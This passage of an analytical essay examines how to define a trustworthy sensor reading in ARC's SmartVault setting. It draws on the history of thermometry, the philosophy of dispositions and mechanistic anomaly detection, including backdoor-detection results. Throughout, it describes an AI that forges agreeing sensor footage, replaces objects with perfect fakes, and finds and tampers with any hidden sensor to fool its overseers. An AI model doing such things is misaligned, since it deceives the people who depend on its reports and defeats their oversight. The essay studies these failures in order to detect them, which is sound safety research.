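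A camera with a common fault has presumably departed from its design, but a camera can also mislead when every part does what its designers specified. In the case of the taped photograph, the lens focuses the light that reaches it, the chip registers that light and the cable carries the signal, all as designed, yet the monitor shows a diamond that is gone. The designers could add to the specification that the lens must have a clear view of the pedestal. But a camera may also have a maintenance mode that displays a stored test picture, and a plan that triggers this mode uses the design exactly as built. If the designers reply that the camera's purpose was to show whether the diamond is there, their definition of a sound camera again depends on the diamond. A more promising related approach describes the normal cause of a reading, the ordinary causal process by which it comes to match the fact,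 instead of the condition of the parts.

The last candidate is agreement among sensors. A camera, a scale under the pedestal and a heat probe work on different principles, and the owner might count their readings as sound whenever all of them indicate a diamond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* attributes a good argument for trusting such agreement to realists about measurement, who think that measured quantities have values independent of the measuring. They argue that different procedures often give similar results, and that the natural explanation is that the procedures are sensitive to the same facts.

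Another explanation is that something has affected all of them. Suppose each sensor, by its own separate fault, indicates a missing diamond as present once in a hundred times. Suppose also that with probability $c$ a single cause makes all of them do so together. If the diamond is gone, the probability that $n$ sensors all show it is

$$c + (1-c)\,(0.01)^n.$$

With $c$ at one in a thousand, this is about 1.1% for one sensor, 0.11% for two and 0.10% for three. Adding hundreds more sensors would not bring it below 0.10%. $c$ is small only if nothing is looking for common causes. Nearly all plans that lose the diamond and still score well on footage from every sensor will have such a cause. The forum post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* uses the term "fake positives" for cases where tampering makes every measurement positive.

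The owner could demand that the sensors be independent, meaning that once you know whether the diamond is present, knowing one sensor's errors doesn't help you predict another's. Checking this requires a record of when the sensors were wrong, and so a record of where the diamond was. The owner can ask for separate power supplies, builders and cables without such a record. These are conditions of the substantial kind, and sensors that meet them could still err from a shared cause that nobody thought of.

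In 1927, Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, considered an extreme version of the shared cause, an undetectable force that stretches every object by the same proportion whenever anyone moves it. Comparing rulers would reveal nothing, since they would all stretch. Reichenbach concluded that "a measuring rod keeps its length when moved" is a rule people adopt for using the word "length", not something they discover. The owner can't adopt "sensors that agree are right" in the same way, because if the sensors agree and the diamond is gone, a jeweller who later comes to buy it will find it missing.

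All of these specifications that an engineer could check without knowing about the diamond allow a case in which the camera passes but the picture is false, and each repair that would exclude every such case does so by mentioning the diamond. This doesn't prove that no specification could avoid both problems, but the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks one exists.

### Presuming that nobody has tampered

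Wright also faced an open-ended list when he turned to intentions. A person who sincerely judges that they intend to go shopping is usually right, unless they are deceiving themselves. There is no complete list of the ways to deceive oneself, so "S is not self-deceived" risks meaning "S is in no condition that would make S wrong". Wright takes this requirement out of C and treats it as a default presumption, which people hold until there is evidence of self-deception, typically a clash between what someone claims to intend and what they go on to do. Without it, the equation is not certain, but it is reasonable to believe as long as no such evidence turns up.

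Owners of ordinary vaults already trust their cameras unless something looks wrong, and they would be foolish to demand proof that rules out every trick. Presuming that a camera is untampered also avoids a circular definition, since nobody has to define "untampered" to presume it.

The presumption has two weaknesses in the SmartVault. First, it is a rule for when the owner may believe the monitor, but a reasonable belief can be false, and the definition needs a condition for truth. Second, it relies on deception leaving signs. A self-deceiver's actions tend to reveal the self-deception because nobody chose those actions to fit the claim. The AI's plans, however, were selected by a search that penalized visible clashes between two sensors. The owner therefore learns little when no clash appears, since the sensors would agree after a successful theft as well as after a quiet night.

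### What a circular equation can still teach

One reply is that the equation is circular but still worth stating. Johnston originally proposed that a response-dependent concept and the concept of the response are *interdependent*. An equation that connects them can be informative even if neither can be explained without the other, much as a person can learn something from being told that a buyer is someone to whom a seller sells.

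The philosopher Philip Pettit adds that theorists, rather than ordinary speakers, formulate the equations. People learn the word "red" from examples and from being corrected, and may have no notion of normal conditions. A theorist can then look at how they correct each other and write down the equation that fits their practice. The same could be true of "diamond" and "working camera". People learned what diamonds are partly by looking at them, and learned to distrust some ways of looking when the results did not fit with the rest.

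This reply is right about what a circular equation can do. "A working sensor shows a diamond exactly when there is one" is an equation with two unknowns, whether the sensor works and whether the diamond is there. It rules out half of the combinations. For example, the camera cannot be working if it shows a diamond and the pedestal is empty. Anyone who can determine one unknown by other means can infer the other. An owner who puts the diamond on the pedestal, checks the monitor, then removes the diamond and checks again learns something about the camera, and can use the camera the next day to learn something about the diamond.

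But the equation doesn't provide another way to find either unknown. Someone who has to judge whether the reporter's "yes" is right on a night when the AI ran the building knows neither, and knowing that each depends on the other doesn't help them decide.

### How people calibrated thermometers without knowing the temperature

The other reply is historical. If people had to know the truth before they could say which instruments work, they could never have built the first reliable thermometer. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how they did it in a book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes, follows that book chapter by chapter.

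Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek for "law". Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that they cannot observe. They observe Y, the height of a liquid in a tube, and infer X by a law $X = f(Y)$. To test the law they would need values of both X and Y, but they have no other way to get X. This mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings, even when they all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. In the same warm bath, a mercury thermometer might read 50, an alcohol one 44 and a water one 26.

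In 1772 Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer fluids by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to reach a temperature halfway between the two. On a scale that put boiling water at 80 degrees, the mixture should have read 40. De Luc found 38.6 with mercury, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water, and concluded that mercury was the best fluid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it rises. John Dalton denied this and held that the true temperatures of mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they were lower, and nobody could check who was right without a thermometer that everyone already trusted.

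Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of a single type agree with each other, because a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, up to about 340°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Regnault had shown air to be more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct.

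Regnault used mercury thermometers, which his own tests had discredited, to find the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometer. NYU's notes explain that this did little harm, because the tubes held little air, mercury and air thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures, and the final readings still had to pass the test of agreement. He could use an imperfect instrument where its errors were small to build a better one for the range where they were large.

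Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, traces it from people's feelings of hot and cold. People noticed that fluids tend to expand when things feel warmer, and built tubes without scales to show the expansion. These devices then contradicted the feelings that had first given people reason to trust them. They showed, for example, that caves are warmer in summer than in winter. People trusted the devices over their feelings because the devices gave steadier results across places and observers.

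So the circularity alone does not defeat the observation standard. People found good reasons to call some thermometers better than others without having access to the true temperature. An objection that would also have ruled out thermometry must be too strong.

However, Chang justifies the results by how well they fit with the rest of the system, and does not claim that the process led to the truth. In his view, scientific progress can't mean getting closer to a truth that nobody can reach independently. That is acceptable for a temperature scale, which is partly a matter of convention. It isn't enough for the vault, because the owner wants to know whether a stone is on a pedestal, not whether their beliefs about it fit together.

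Isaac offers the owner a stronger conclusion. He argues that when procedures based on different theories arrive at the same number, they have found a stable feature of the world, because for them to agree, in a phrase he takes from George Smith, "the empirical world has to cooperate". Jean Perrin calculated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jostling of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of an electron using drops of oil, and his result led to nearly the same number. The jostling that Perrin used as evidence could only interfere with Millikan's experiment, so the agreement did not come from a shared method.

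### Calibration against an opponent

A deceiver can supply the agreement without that cooperation. Regnault's test detects instruments that disagree, and he could rely on it because the causes of error in mercury thermometers, such as the way glass expands, were the same whether or not anyone was checking. In the SmartVault, agreement among the sensors is part of what makes footage look good, so the search selects for it. Forged readings may even agree better than genuine ones. Regnault's two air thermometers were 0.29 degrees apart at the top of their range, while a program that writes every reading can make the differences as small or as realistic as its task requires.

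Repeated correction can also make matters worse. Isaac describes how laboratories compute the world's standard time as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to clocks that have agreed with past averages. This is sensible when clocks drift for unrelated reasons. Suppose the owner does the same with five sensors, starting with equal weights and halving the weight of any sensor that disagrees with the majority that night. If a thief controls three of them, each correction makes the weighted result a worse guide to whether the diamond is there. The two honest sensors start with 40% of the total weight, but have 25% after one night and about 8% after three.

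Chang's account covers part of this. NYU's notes list two ways in which Regnault's method might have given no verdict. Several types of thermometer might each have given consistent readings but disagreed with the other types, or no type might have been consistent. In both cases the experimenter would at least have seen that something was unresolved. A successful forger produces a clear but wrong verdict, and Regnault faced no one trying to do that.

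As with the thermometers, the owner can still calibrate the cameras before the AI controls anything, when errors have ordinary causes and agreement is good evidence. They can also keep testing afterwards by secretly removing the diamond on nights chosen by coin toss and checking whether the monitors show it missing. A photograph over the lens would fail the first test. To pass with forged footage, the AI would have to track where the diamond is and show an empty pedestal whenever the owner has removed it. That is much harder, though not impossible if the AI can tell a test from a theft.

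The early calibration establishes that the cameras were reliable then. To rely on them tonight, the owner needs a reason to think that whatever connected the diamond to the picture during the test still connects them.

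## Defining a reliable reading by its normal cause

On the calibration nights, light from the diamond reached the lens, the chip registered it and the monitor showed a diamond. That process is the picture's normal cause. Under the specification that the Alignment Research Center leans towards, the question is whether tonight's picture looks right for the same reason. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the light comes from the photograph, so the picture has a different cause.

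Christiano and colleagues first used the idea in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge to explain what answers to their narrow questions have to settle.

### Other histories behind a normal-looking picture

Their main concern is people rather than diamonds. Someone who watches predicted footage of people living ordinary lives will assume a simple causal story, in which an AI kept these people safe, they carried on as usual, and working sensors recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage:

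- The data never came from the camera.
- The camera's light detectors failed.
- The camera works but faces a moving picture of a person.
- It faces a machine that someone built to look like a person.
- It faces actors trained to look happy.
- The original people are there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

An engineer might discover the first two by inspecting the equipment. In the other four, the camera is in good condition and the problem is in front of it, so no description of a camera in good condition could exclude them.

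In each of these histories, somebody had to do extra work. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if someone made it do so. When real people are in front of the camera, nobody has to arrange this. Defining a reliable reading by its normal cause therefore has an advantage over listing known attacks, because any trick departs from the normal cause, even one nobody foresaw.

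Christiano and colleagues require only that the AI not claim the normal story is true when it isn't. The AI needn't describe the trick, which may involve technology that people have no words for, and it may even attribute the picture to chance. They offer this requirement as an informal guide for judging whether a training method has failed.

### The chair, the ship, miasma and the strawberry

They test the idea on cases where the right answer is unclear. In one, a person asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI represents the world as physical fields that change constantly, and has no variable for a chair that persists. It should still answer "yes", because in the person's model the chair's persistence explains why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05. If someone swapped the chair for a lookalike in between, the two look alike because that person chose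 a matching replacement. If someone replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but the question about causes still has a clear answer, since it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

In the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, people gradually replace a ship's parts until none of the originals is left. The ship keeps its appearance because people tend to replace each part with a similar one. Christiano and colleagues don't much mind whether the AI calls it the same ship, as long as the AI distinguishes its history from that of a ship nobody has touched. Similarly, if a thief replaced a diamond atom by atom, the owner could at least learn that it looks unchanged because someone has been rebuilding it.

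In the third case, the overseers believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI knows that viruses do. If ten people catch flu at a party, the intuitively right answer is that miasma was present, because the overseers use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone instead poisoned the guests one by one, the pattern would be the same, but "miasma" would be the wrong answer. A word can therefore refer to the usual cause of a pattern even when its users are wrong about what that cause is. Christiano and colleagues treat this only as an intuition, because the overseers' theory is so thin that many questions about miasma are ambiguous.

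How much of a cause has to be normal depends on what people already believe about it. Suppose Bob picks 7 as a random number because a tiny machine in his brain nudged a neuron. The AI may call this randomness, since nobody had a better explanation for the choice. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts and makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, the AI would be wrong to answer that he learned this at school. The 2021 report acknowledges that allowing the answer about randomness weakens the test, because a clever plan that influences people in ways they can't model can't be distinguished from noise. The test therefore won't catch subtle manipulation.

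The last case is a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no answer. Christiano and colleagues propose to keep asking why the thing is as it is. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The explanation for the manufactured one soon involves methods that people don't understand. The owner of the vault can likewise ask whether the stone on the pedestal has an ordinary history that leads back to the stone they put there before the AI took over. They can do this without deciding which arrangements of carbon count as their diamond.

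### From a question to a procedure

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, turns this into a procedure:

1. Collect trusted data, a set of nights on which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find an explanation, $\pi$, of why the predictor forecasts such orderly pictures on those nights. Millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree about it, and it looks the same from one frame to the next.
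3. On a new night for which the predictor also forecasts a diamond, check whether $\pi$ accounts for the forecast, and flag the night if it doesn't.

The procedure examines the predictor's computation, which should reflect any doctoring that it correctly forecasts, and not the vault.

In one sense the predictor forecasts a steady diamond because people trained it to match reality, and real diamonds are steady. That explanation doesn't help here, because it would apply equally to a doctored picture that the predictor forecast correctly. $\pi$ has to describe how the model's weights turn these inputs into this output, and it will differ between predictors. One predictor may treat objects as basic and represent them as persisting, while another may simulate physics, so persistence follows from how light reflects off atoms.

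Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and $\pi$ is that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but only because the robber made the fake look like the diamond. The atoms didn't stay in place, so $\pi$ doesn't apply. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, $\pi$ fails because the camera no longer receives light from those atoms.

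Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances are too weak to move them. Swapping in the replica was an enormous disturbance, which someone engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged. The Alignment Research Center suggests that if a robber does something and the diamond still appears for the normal reason, we can plausibly define what he did as "not stealing the diamond". This is the closest the center comes to defining the fact itself.

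More generally, let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the model's output on input $x$, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted data. For a new input $x^*$, the procedure determines how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on the trusted data. *MAD Agenda*, an independent researcher's plan of work on the problem, warns against confusing this with a search for strange inputs. The model may process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary one in a strange way.

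### What counts as an explanation

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it has no adequate definition of "explanation". It favours heuristic arguments, which estimate how a computation will behave by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection. A further argument can overturn even a good one. The center doesn't require a proof, since nobody expects to prove from a complex model's weights that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later. It also mentions causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that tests a hypothesis about a model by swapping internal values that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right.

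The 2021 report gives a small example of what a good explanation adds. Running the predictor on many inputs can verify that it predicts diamonds will stay put. But suppose one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them. That weight is a much shorter explanation of the pattern, and on a new night someone could check whether the second neuron is active because of the first.

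### An explanation that covers the thefts too

One objection is that a single explanation may cover both safe and unsafe nights. "The monitor shows whatever light arrives from the direction of the pedestal" is true of every trusted night and of the night with the photograph. Tampering may even be part of the best explanation of the trusted data, because a good predictor assigns it a small probability every night.

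The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes to divide the explanation into parts, and ask whether the trusted data can do without the part responsible for tonight's picture. Suppose that over 10,000 trusted nights the predictor attributes the diamond's safe appearance to three causes:

| Cause | Expected nights, first case | Expected nights, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 9,500 | 9,994 |
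| A locked door stops a burglar | 499 | 5 |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 1 | 1 |

The owner doesn't know which of these causes are bad, but prepared the data carefully and is confident that bad causes account for at most 10 of the 10,000 nights. Any set of causes that covers at least 9,990 nights might therefore be the complete set of good ones. The procedure flags a new night if at least one such set doesn't explain that night's picture.

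In the first case, if someone tampers tonight, the first two causes cover 9,999 nights but don't explain tonight's picture, so the procedure flags it. If the door stops a burglar tonight, every set of causes that covers 9,990 nights must include the door, so the procedure doesn't flag the night. The procedure distinguishes the theft from the foiled burglary without anyone labelling either cause as good or bad.

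This works only if people split the explanation into the right parts. They have to split "whatever light arrives from the pedestal" into light from a stone and light from a photograph. But if they may split it however they like, some division will leave out tonight's picture no matter what happened, and the procedure will flag every night. The Alignment Research Center says the parts should be like the terms of a sum, but it has no general rule for finding them.

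A related worry is that the predictor's own notion of a persisting object may have matched ours on the trusted nights by accident, and may also cover a future theft. The best reply is that every false picture takes extra work to produce. If the diamond is gone and the picture is still perfect, someone is keeping it perfect. The predictor has to compute the effects of what they do, and this computation should appear as a part of the explanation that the trusted nights didn't need. That is plausible, but nobody can establish it until someone defines what counts as a part of an explanation.

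### New ways to protect a diamond

The second case in the table shows a different problem. The door now stops burglars so rarely that "nobody tries to steal it" alone accounts for 9,994 nights. When the door does stop a burglar, the procedure flags the picture just as it would flag tampering. Something the AI has just invented has no trusted nights, so the owner would get an alarm whenever the AI used a new defence, even if they bought the AI for its ingenuity.

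The Alignment Research Center regards this as a severe problem and offers three replies. First, the AI can still do much that no human could, as long as the usual mechanism still produces the camera's picture of the diamond. Second, a false alarm may be tolerable if it only brings in human overseers. Third, a second sensor can help specify which part of the causal chain has to be normal.

Suppose there is also a pressure plate under the diamond. On a trusted night, the diamond's safety causes the good readings from both the camera and the plate. If the AI stops a thief in some new way, the diamond's safety still causes both readings, although what kept it safe is new. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the diamond's safety causes neither reading. The procedure therefore looks for an explanation that accounts for each of tonight's readings separately, however new the cause, while accounting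 for as little as possible of their agreement. With the new defence, the explanation has to include the diamond's safety to account for each reading. The diamond's safety is also what makes the readings agree on trusted nights, so the explanation accounts for their agreement too and the procedure passes the night. With tampering, "the robber altered the camera" and "the robber altered the plate" account for the readings one by one. The trusted nights give no reason to add that the robber also explains their agreement, so the agreement stays unexplained and the procedure flags the night.

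The Alignment Research Center set this idea aside until it has a better account of explanation. One problem for that account is that two sensors pick out whatever they both respond to. A fake with the right look and weight also causes both readings from the pedestal, and it may sit at the same point where a real diamond would. A heat probe would rule out some fakes, but the owner would be adding sensors again.

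### Which period counts as normal

"Normal" here means normal for the trusted nights, so someone has to vouch for those nights. If the jeweller sold the owner moissanite, tonight's picture has the same cause as every earlier one, and the procedure raises no alarm even though "the diamond is there" has been false all along. The definition of an untampered sensor is still circular, but less so, because the owner needs to know only where the diamond was on past nights of their own choosing, when they could check by hand, not where it is tonight.

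Choosing a later period is worse because tampering might have become routine by then, which is the reason for tracing the strawberry back to a time before the AI acted. The owner also cannot define what is normal by counting what is common. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people would slowly go mad in most mixtures of air, though not in the one they breathe. An AI that averaged over all possible atmospheres would conclude that sanity was the anomaly. Christiano and colleagues prefer to presume in favour of the conditions to which people are adapted, rather than whatever would happen by default, because the default may already include somebody's manipulation.

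An old reference period can become outdated. After ten years the owner may have replaced every camera, and untampered pictures from the new ones may not have the same cause as the old pictures. The owner then has to add recent nights to the trusted set, and each addition could include nights when the pictures were tampered with.

### What researchers have shown so far

Experimenters mostly test anomaly detectors on backdoors. They train a model to behave normally except when its input contains a trigger, so they know which mechanism produced each output and can count the detector's mistakes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models with built-in quirks that make them answer wrongly in some contexts. Their detectors did not assume that a rare codeword or pattern in the input caused the odd behavior. Some detectors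 separated normal from anomalous answers well on some tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better evaluations.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports stronger results with a different technique. The technique measures how far the trusted data account for a model's behavior on a new input, using influence functions, which estimate how an output depends on particular examples. Given one backdoored and one normal input to a language model, the detector ranks the backdoored one as more anomalous at least 98% of the time, for every type of backdoor tested. It still works when an attacker has disguised the model's internal activity well enough to defeat detectors that inspect that activity directly.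 Preliminary evidence suggests that it also detects images unlike the training data. This could help the owner of a vault, but the detector may also flag a harmless new defence because it too is unlike the training data.

These detectors skip the second step of the procedure. They measure whether a new case resembles the trusted ones, but do not produce a $\pi$ that explains why the trusted pictures are coherent.

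Research on explanation has become more concrete and less focused on the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how the group narrowed its goal in 2025 to understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes the conjecture behind it, the matching sampling principle. It holds that an algorithm that exploits the structure of the computation can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. This gives a measurable standard for a good explanation, which should predict the model's behavior at least as accurately as sampling does for the same effort.

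*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, reports a success with multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. An algorithm that reads only the weights estimates the network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. This result holds on average over networks with random weights. Training adds structure to the weights, and the account says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use such structure. It lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, mostly set aside for now, and adds that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture".

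Christiano, who has returned to lead the group, is still hopeful. In *Returning to ARC*, he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He puts the chance that the group achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes explanations would let people define training objectives by the causes of what they observe, but says the group has spent little time on this lately because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. So there is some evidence that detectors can tell different mechanisms apart, but no working version yet of the test the owner needs.

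### The actual cause and the imagined observer

If the test did work, it would avoid much of what makes the observation standard hard to write down, because it depends on what produced the picture the owner actually has. Nobody would have to decide who the gemmologists are, how long they stay, what they believe, or how they got into the vault without disturbing the burglar. The owner would instead have to supply a trusted set of nights, a limit on how much tampering that set contains, and an account of what counts as an explanation.

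The test also answers a narrower question than whether the diamond is there. Suppose that during a break-in the AI takes the diamond off the pedestal, hides it, and puts it back, all between two frames of video. The diamond is there and the picture is accurate, yet $\pi$ fails as it did when the robber left a fake. Or suppose the camera enters its maintenance mode and displays a stored picture while the diamond sits undisturbed in front of it. Gemmologists who went in would answer "yes" in both cases. The test can establish only that neither case is the usual one, and it gives the same result for a theft.

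A normal cause is therefore at most a sufficient condition for the picture to be right, which is not enough to define "the diamond is in the vault". It may be enough for choosing plans, since the owner can reject every flagged plan without finding out what would have happened to the diamond, although this means rejecting some good plans too.

The test has a more awkward gap as a source of training labels. When the monitor shows a diamond, the owner can label the answer "yes" if the test raises no alarm, but has no label if it does. So the only label the test yields on these nights is "yes", which is also the human simulator's answer on all of them.

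## When inspection changes the fact or hides it

The normal-cause test gives the owner no answer on a night when it raises an alarm. Anyone who wants an answer for every night has to go back to what the gemmologists would conclude if they came. But their visit can change what is in the vault. If opening the door sets off a charge that burns the diamond, the gemmologists would find an empty pedestal. The definition would then make "no" the correct answer for three in the morning, even though the door was shut and the diamond was there.

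Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that concern how a thing would respond to something. The obvious definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis, is that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a test if and only if it would respond that way if tested. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and Quine all accepted this analysis, but most philosophers now think that counterexamples have refuted it, and those counterexamples also apply to the vault.

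### Finks

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to an electro-fink, a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so it is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead while untouched. The device could also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched. David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit breaker does roughly this.

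A fink is an arrangement in which testing for a fact changes that fact. The fact can be a color as well as a disposition to conduct electricity or to break. Mark Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) describes a shy chameleon that is green in the dark, senses when someone is about to look at it, and blushes bright red. Anyone who looked would see red, but the chameleon in the dark is still green.

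Johnston admits the chameleon is bizarre, but he points to something similar in our own eyes. Rhodopsin, a light-sensitive chemical in the retina, is crimson in the dark, and light turns it yellow and then transparent. Any light good enough to see it by would normally change its colour. People know it is crimson because they have viewed it in light too weak to cause the change. The owner of the vault might also find a gentler test, such as scanning the room through the wall instead of opening the door. But there may be no test gentle enough, and a thief can build a trap that also reacts to scanners.

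### Masks, antidotes and mimics

A mask leaves the fact in place but stops the test from showing it. Johnston's example is a fragile glass cup with packing inside. A blow normally breaks a few bonds in the glass, deforms the cup, and then breaks many more bonds, shattering it. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup survives the blow, but the glass is still as fragile as before. In the vault, a mirror could mask the diamond by making the pedestal look bare.

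Alexander Bird (1998) called this kind of interference an "antidote". Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, credits him with the example of a person who swallows poison and then takes the antidote. The poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows it, but this person survives because the antidote stops the poison from doing any more damage.

A mimic makes a test come out as if the fact held when it doesn't. Johnston imagines a gold chalice that isn't fragile and an angel who has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would break if dropped, but only because of the angel.

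### Four vaults

The table applies these ideas to the gemmologists. The owner's question is whether the diamond is on the pedestal at three in the morning.

| Vault | Fact at three | What an inspection would do | What the gemmologists would conclude | Does the definition get it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | The diamond is there | Leave it alone | "Yes" | Right |
| Booby trap | The diamond is there | Destroy it when the door opens | "No" | Wrong |
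| Returning thief | The diamond is gone | Make the thief put it back as inspectors approach | "Yes" | Wrong |
| Perfect fake | The diamond is gone | Leave the fake alone | "Yes" | Wrong |

The booby trap and the returning thief are finks. In both cases the gemmologists reach the right conclusion about the vault they are standing in, but their arrival has changed what is on the pedestal. More skill and better instruments would not prevent their mistake about three o'clock.

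Inspecting the perfect fake changes nothing on the pedestal, and the gemmologists are wrong about what is there. The fake masks an absence, because it stops them from finding out that the diamond has gone, and it also mimics a presence, because it produces the verdict that a real diamond would have produced. Better instruments would expose an ordinary fake, but the one in the table passes every test. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that could make such fakes by secretly building tiny machines, which take apart the objects in a room and replace them with copies that look the same. If somebody breaks a fake egg to check it, the machines make the sound of a cracking shell and supply a yolk in time.

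### The conditional fallacy

Robert Shope named the general mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Suppose someone analyses a fact P by saying that P holds if and only if result R would follow were condition C to hold. The analysis fails if C would change whether P holds, because the conditional then describes P as it would be under C rather than as it is.

The gemmologists' condition of "nobody interfering" can cause the same problem as opening the door, because it seems to exclude every thief. Suppose a thief took the diamond at two o'clock. To satisfy the condition, we have to imagine a night on which nobody interfered. On that night the diamond would never have left the pedestal, and the gemmologists would have found it there. The definition therefore makes "yes" the correct answer even though the diamond is gone. To avoid this, the condition has to forbid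 interference with the inspection while keeping the earlier theft, and that requires a rule for which hypothetical situation counts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis of dispositions by rejecting the counterexamples. They hold that the packed cup isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Kroll replies that if they were right, it would be hard to see why so many people have thought otherwise. Even if the defence works for cups, it doesn't work for the vault, because nobody would accept that a diamond behind a booby-trapped door isn't in the vault.

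Choi himself uses a fink to separate dispositions from other properties. He describes a triangle with an internal feature that would turn it into a rectangle if someone started to count its corners. The count would be four, but the figure has three corners until the counting starts. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* develops this into a proposed test, on which properties such as shape can have a fink inside the object itself but dispositions cannot. Other philosophers dispute the claim about dispositions. The triangle matters for the vault because no condition about the surroundings would remove its fink. A stone that crumbled under the gemmologists' lamp would cause the same error without anyone interfering.

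### An AI that hunts for sensors

One way to try to avoid this trouble is to imagine extra sensors instead of extra people. The Alignment Research Center considers a strategy in which the owner installs randomly chosen sensors and trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The owner then uses the model to predict the readings of many sensors that were never installed, and shows these predictions to a person. The predicted readings are the extra evidence $w$ that the observation standard relies on.

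Suppose that the AI searches the building for sensors and tampers with any that it finds. The owner asks what a camera behind the ventilation grille would have shown. If that camera had existed, the AI would have found it and made it show a diamond. The Alignment Research Center concludes that it may be "correct" for the model to report what the tampered camera would show. Asking about more hypothetical cameras would get the same answer, because the AI would have tampered with those too.

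Here the test changes the sensor and leaves the pedestal alone. David Lewis discusses a similar case, in which a yellow disc is disposed to give him a sensation of yellow and he is disposed to have that sensation when he encounters the disc. Suppose that encountering the disc would remove his disposition but leave the disc unchanged. In his view, the disc would still be disposed to affect him as he would be if he hadn't changed. He applies this to "killer yellow", Saul Kripke's imagined shade that instantly kills anyone who looks at it. The shade could still be disposed to look yellow, even though anyone who looked at it would die before having the sensation. Similarly, the owner could ask what the camera behind the grille would show if it kept its ability to register what was in front of it.

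A reader who commented on the Alignment Research Center's post suggested a way to train a model to answer such questions:

1. Record from a microphone in the vault while a robot arm tampers with it so that it no longer picks up footsteps.
2. Replace it with a fresh microphone of the same design, and have somebody walk past in view of a camera.
3. Splice the recordings together, with a tampering signal in place of the sound made during the tampering.
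4. Train the model to predict the spliced recording from the arm's movements and the camera footage.

A model that expected the tampering to silence the microphone permanently would do badly, because the footsteps are in the recording. The reader argued that a model can answer a thought experiment about a sensor without supposing that the sensor exists. This seems a reasonable way to teach a model to ignore the kinds of damage the owner has staged, but it is less clear that the model would also ignore kinds of tampering that nobody has thought to stage. Even an undamaged camera would show a diamond if the AI put a photograph of one in front of it.

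### Asking about the moment before the visit

A simpler repair is to make the question about a time before the visit. The gemmologists could arrive at one minute past three and say whether the diamond was there at three. If the hypothetical night matches the real one until they arrive, the pedestal held the same thing at three on both nights, and nothing the gemmologists set off afterwards can change that.

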